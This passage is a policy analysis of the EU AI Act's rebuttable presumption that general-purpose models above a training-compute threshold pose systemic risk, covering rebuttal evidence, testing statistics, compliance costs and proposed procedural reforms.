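Under the guidelines, the Commission will reject a rebuttal that rests on precautions such as safety testing and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The presumption concerns what the model can do, and these precautions are mostly evidence of how careful the developer is. Someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals, and a criminal might find a way around them that the testers missed.

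An exemption would also end the legal duty to maintain the precautions that had justified it. The company could then cut its monitoring staff to save money. It would have to tell the Commission about any substantial change in the facts, but if it failed to do so, the Commission might not find out.

The company can fairly object that the law classifies it together with careless rivals. Once classified, however, it can count its existing safeguards towards its duty to mitigate risks. The guidelines also require measures to be proportionate to the risks, so a careful company should have less left to do. Its extra costs come mainly from testing and documenting what it already does, which is a burden but a much smaller one than building the safeguards again.

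The distinction between a model's capabilities and its safeguards is less clear than the guidelines suggest. Training a model to refuse questions about viruses is a safeguard, because the knowledge remains in the model. But a company could also remove virology papers from the training data so that the model never learns the subject. The Commission asks providers to describe their data selection because it affects capabilities, but it rules out arguments based on mitigations, and filtering is arguably both data selection and a mitigation. It would make sense to count filtering in a provider's favour if tests confirmed that the model lacked the ability and that someone who stole the model could not easily restore it.

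By the same reasoning, a leading model's "specific characteristics" might include strengths confined to low-risk fields. A model could be the best in the world at mathematical proofs and be almost useless for chemistry, biology or computer security. Its provider could accept that it has high-impact capabilities but argue that none of them creates a large-scale risk. This kind of rebuttal may rarely succeed, because such a model might be too specialised to count as general-purpose.

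### What rebuttal does for the five complaints

The right to rebut does little to answer the objection that developers are blamed without fault, because a developer isn't accused of anything when its model crosses the threshold. Rebuttal can remove the "systemic risk" label from a model that doesn't deserve it. This matters more to open-source developers, since the European Commission notes that open-source models with systemic risk lose exemptions from certain documentation duties. But an unsuccessful rebuttal could make the label more damaging, because customers may think officials found the model dangerous when the company only failed to prove that its model was behind its competitors' models.

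The right to rebut does little to address the complaint about **misuse by others**. A provider might sell only to hospitals it has checked, but Article 52(2) refers to the model's characteristics, and choosing trustworthy customers looks like a safeguard rather than a characteristic of the model. The provider of a lagging model escapes the duty to mitigate misuse along with its other duties, but the provider of a leading model must still prepare for misuse by criminals it has no connection with.

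Rebuttal helps most with **judgment by category**. The company whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can get a decision about that model, which no developer in California can. The decision still depends on whether the model belongs to a category, the most advanced models, but that category is closer to the Act's concern than training compute is. In Hooker's example, a company's model uses more compute because it covers forty languages. If the model is no more capable than smaller rivals, the company can submit benchmark scores to show this.

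The right to rebut has a mixed effect on **unequal treatment**. Two models with equally modest capabilities, trained with 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, can both avoid the extra duties, although only the second developer has to prepare a rebuttal. The right does not affect dangerous models below the threshold, and companies with good lawyers may win rebuttals that others with similar models lose.

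The right to rebut may also come too late to prevent bad incentives near the threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that counting compute cumulatively could lead companies that modify other firms' models to avoid minor safety modifications. The final guidelines mostly protect these companies, because they become providers only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. But a provider must keep counting its own training compute throughout the model's life. If it has used 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP, using another 10^23 to make the model safer would take it over the threshold.

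The right to rebut appears to worsen only one complaint, that the burden of proof is reversed. A fixed trigger requires no proof, while Article 52 requires a provider contesting its classification to produce evidence and probably to persuade the Commission. But a provider that doesn't contest is in the same position as under a fixed trigger with the same duties, so having the option does not harm it. The burden becomes a real grievance only if legislators impose heavier duties than they otherwise would because they assume that harmless models can be exempted.

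### Can anyone prove that an ability is missing?

Critics of SB 1047 said that no developer could rule out hazardous capabilities, and statistics support them up to a point. Suppose testers ask a model 300 times for help with a particular attack and it fails every time. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is

(1 − p)^300

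If a model fails in all 300 test attempts, the testers can be fairly confident that it succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, because a model with a 1 percent success rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of failing every time. But a criminal who could try 1,000 times might still expect up to ten successes. With n failed attempts and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n, so the testers would need about three million attempts to get it down to one in a million.

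Even that would only cover requests like the ones they tried. The company also has an incentive not to look very hard, because a low score helps its rebuttal. The Commission should therefore ask not only for the scores but also how much effort went into getting the best performance out of the model.

The AI Act avoids much of this difficulty because the provider of a lagging model can show that the model does worse than the leaders on the same tests, rather than that it can never help with an attack. A few hundred questions may be enough to establish a gap of 30 percentage points. This is much easier than meeting the SB 1047 standard of reasonably excluding a hazard, but it also provides less evidence about how dangerous the model is.

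Comparing a model with the leading ones is also difficult. The industry submission noted that benchmarks quickly become saturated, meaning that most good models get nearly everything right. If the leaders score 97 percent on an old test and the lagging model scores 95, the provider needs a harder test to show the difference. There is no agreed list of tests or rule about how close to the leaders a model must be. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, released a collection of outside studies that includes a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission had given criteria for systemic risk a low priority that year. The burden is hard to call fair while the standard remains so vague.

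### Who should test the model, and who can afford to?

There is a good case for making the developer supply evidence about its own model, because it knows what went into the training data, while regulators may have no access to the model at all. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that European authorities had very little insight into Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The Commission had held four or five meetings with the company, but only the British AI Security Institute had been able to test the model directly.

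The developer is less able than the Commission to compare its model with the most advanced ones. To prove that its model is not among them, it needs to know what they can do, and some of the relevant results may be confidential or concern unreleased models. The Commission receives notifications from all the providers, so it can see more of the field than any one of them. It can also demand information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 29 August 2026. If the answers to such requests are not enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

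In a fair division, the developer would test its own model and the Commission would specify what the results must show. The Commission could publish a set of tests and a score, updated every six months, below which it would normally accept a rebuttal. It could do this without revealing any company's secrets.

The smaller firms that might need to pay for a rebuttal are those that train models at the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that such training cost tens of millions of euros. A company with that budget can usually afford to run some benchmarks, and would probably run them anyway to attract customers. The guidelines do not require an economic study like those large technology companies commission in competition cases. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that new entrants whose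 models present systemic risk will receive support to make compliance easier.

Uncertainty about the Commission's decision may discourage start-ups more than the tests do. A start-up that has spent most of its money on training has to prepare for the full duties in case its rebuttal fails, and it cannot predict how long the Commission will take. Even a cheap rebuttal is pointless if the firm has already spent most of the money for the duties by the time the Commission decides, so a quick decision may protect small firms more than a cheaper application would.

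### Rebuttal compared with a fixed trigger and light duties

California avoids these problems by requiring little of most developers above its threshold and allowing no rebuttals. Which approach is fairer depends on what the duties cost and what they achieve. Suppose that 40 models exceed a threshold and 15 of them are among the most advanced. Full duties cost €5 million per model, a basic test and report cost €500,000, and a rebuttal also costs €500,000. The developers of the other 25 models all rebut the presumption successfully, but if their duties continue until the decision, they spend €2 million per model on them first.

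| Rule | Cost to the developer of a lagging model | Cost to the developer of a leading model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, full duties | €5 million | €5 million | €200 million |
| Rebuttable presumption, duties continue | €2.5 million | €5 million | €137.5 million |
| Rebuttable presumption, duties suspended | €0.5 million | €5 million | €87.5 million |
| Fixed trigger, light duties | €0.5 million | €0.5 million | €20 million |

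A right to rebut is clearly better for the 25 developers than a fixed trigger with full duties. Light duties for everyone would burden them even less, and nobody would have to prove anything or wait for a decision. A developer that only had to file a short report would have little reason to care whether its model was exceptional.

However, most of the saving comes from the 15 leading models, which are the ones the Act is meant to cover. If full duties prevented more than €67.5 million of additional damage in the example, the public would be better off with a rebuttable presumption and suspended duties. The two approaches can also be combined, as in the two-stage system that Heim and Koessler recommended. If all 40 developers had to run a basic test and only models that did well had further duties, no developer would need to rebut a presumption, because the Commission would have to show from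 the results that a model belonged in the higher group.

### Changes to the procedure

The Commission and the EU's legislators could make the presumption much fairer without replacing it. The simplest improvement would be to suspend some duties while the Commission considers a rebuttal. A developer might have to keep its model secure and report serious incidents from the start, but it could postpone the most expensive evaluations. The developer of a leading model could file weak arguments to gain time, but the law could prevent this by suspending duties only for models trained with less than, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and by giving the Commission 45 working days to decide.

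Developers should also be able to rebut the presumption again once they have a finished model. A forecast is the best evidence available before training, but it is odd to hold a company to a pessimistic reading of that forecast when actual results exist. Extending the right of reassessment in Article 52(5) to models classified by compute would allow a second rebuttal. It would also help a developer whose model was impressive on release but ordinary two years later.

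A lower standard of proof near the threshold would reflect how weak the evidence is there. The Commission already considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, but it has not explained how much difference this makes. For models up to three times the threshold, it could adopt something like the American merger procedure. Credible benchmark results would be enough to shift the burden of proof to the Commission, which would then have to show that the model was among the most advanced. The developer of a model at fifty times the threshold would still have to make a much stronger case.

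Measurement error is another reason for leniency. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimates of training compute need only be accurate to within 30 percent, so a model that its provider estimates at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP may have used less than 10^25, in which case the presumption should never have applied.

**Regularly updating the threshold** would spare the most developers, because those with clearly lagging models would not have to file anything. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warned that the compute threshold could quickly become a poor proxy for risk. The industry submission proposed that the Commission raise it to 10^26. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (July 2025) reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher figure, to reduce the burden on local firms, and that experts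 including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission still had not committed to a revision.

In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed reviewing the threshold regularly and adjusting it as technology changes. They thought thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the Commission set the threshold each January at a tenth of the largest known training run, it would now be about 5 × 10^25, and the company with the 1.2 × 10^25 model could ignore it. Applying each new threshold only to training runs that start afterwards would let companies know their duties in advance.

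This would suit the Act's comparative definition but not a law aimed at a fixed danger, so the Commission would still need its existing power to designate smaller models.

Credit for safeguards is the hardest change to get right. It should not exempt a leading model from the system altogether, for the reasons that count against the careful developer's request, but it could reduce how often a company has to repeat its evaluations. According to the industry submission, the third draft of the EU's code of practice contained a version of this idea for "safely derived models". A company that modified a model whose risks the provider had already assessed would not have to repeat the whole assessment if the new version was no more capable and its safeguards were no weaker.

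A law can also reward careful developers by limiting their liability after an accident instead of easing their duties beforehand. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence against certain injury claims. Such a defence would leave testing duties unchanged and move part of the cost of accidents to the victims. Lighter testing for companies with proven safeguards seems fairer, because the saving would come from avoiding unnecessary work.

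How much lighter depends on how well the safeguards work. In the earlier example, a test was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above one in 200. The test would still be worthwhile if safeguards cut that chance from one in four to one in 100, but not if they cut it to one in 1,000. A regulator can find out how well a company's safeguards work only by having someone test them, so even the most careful developer would need at least one thorough evaluation.
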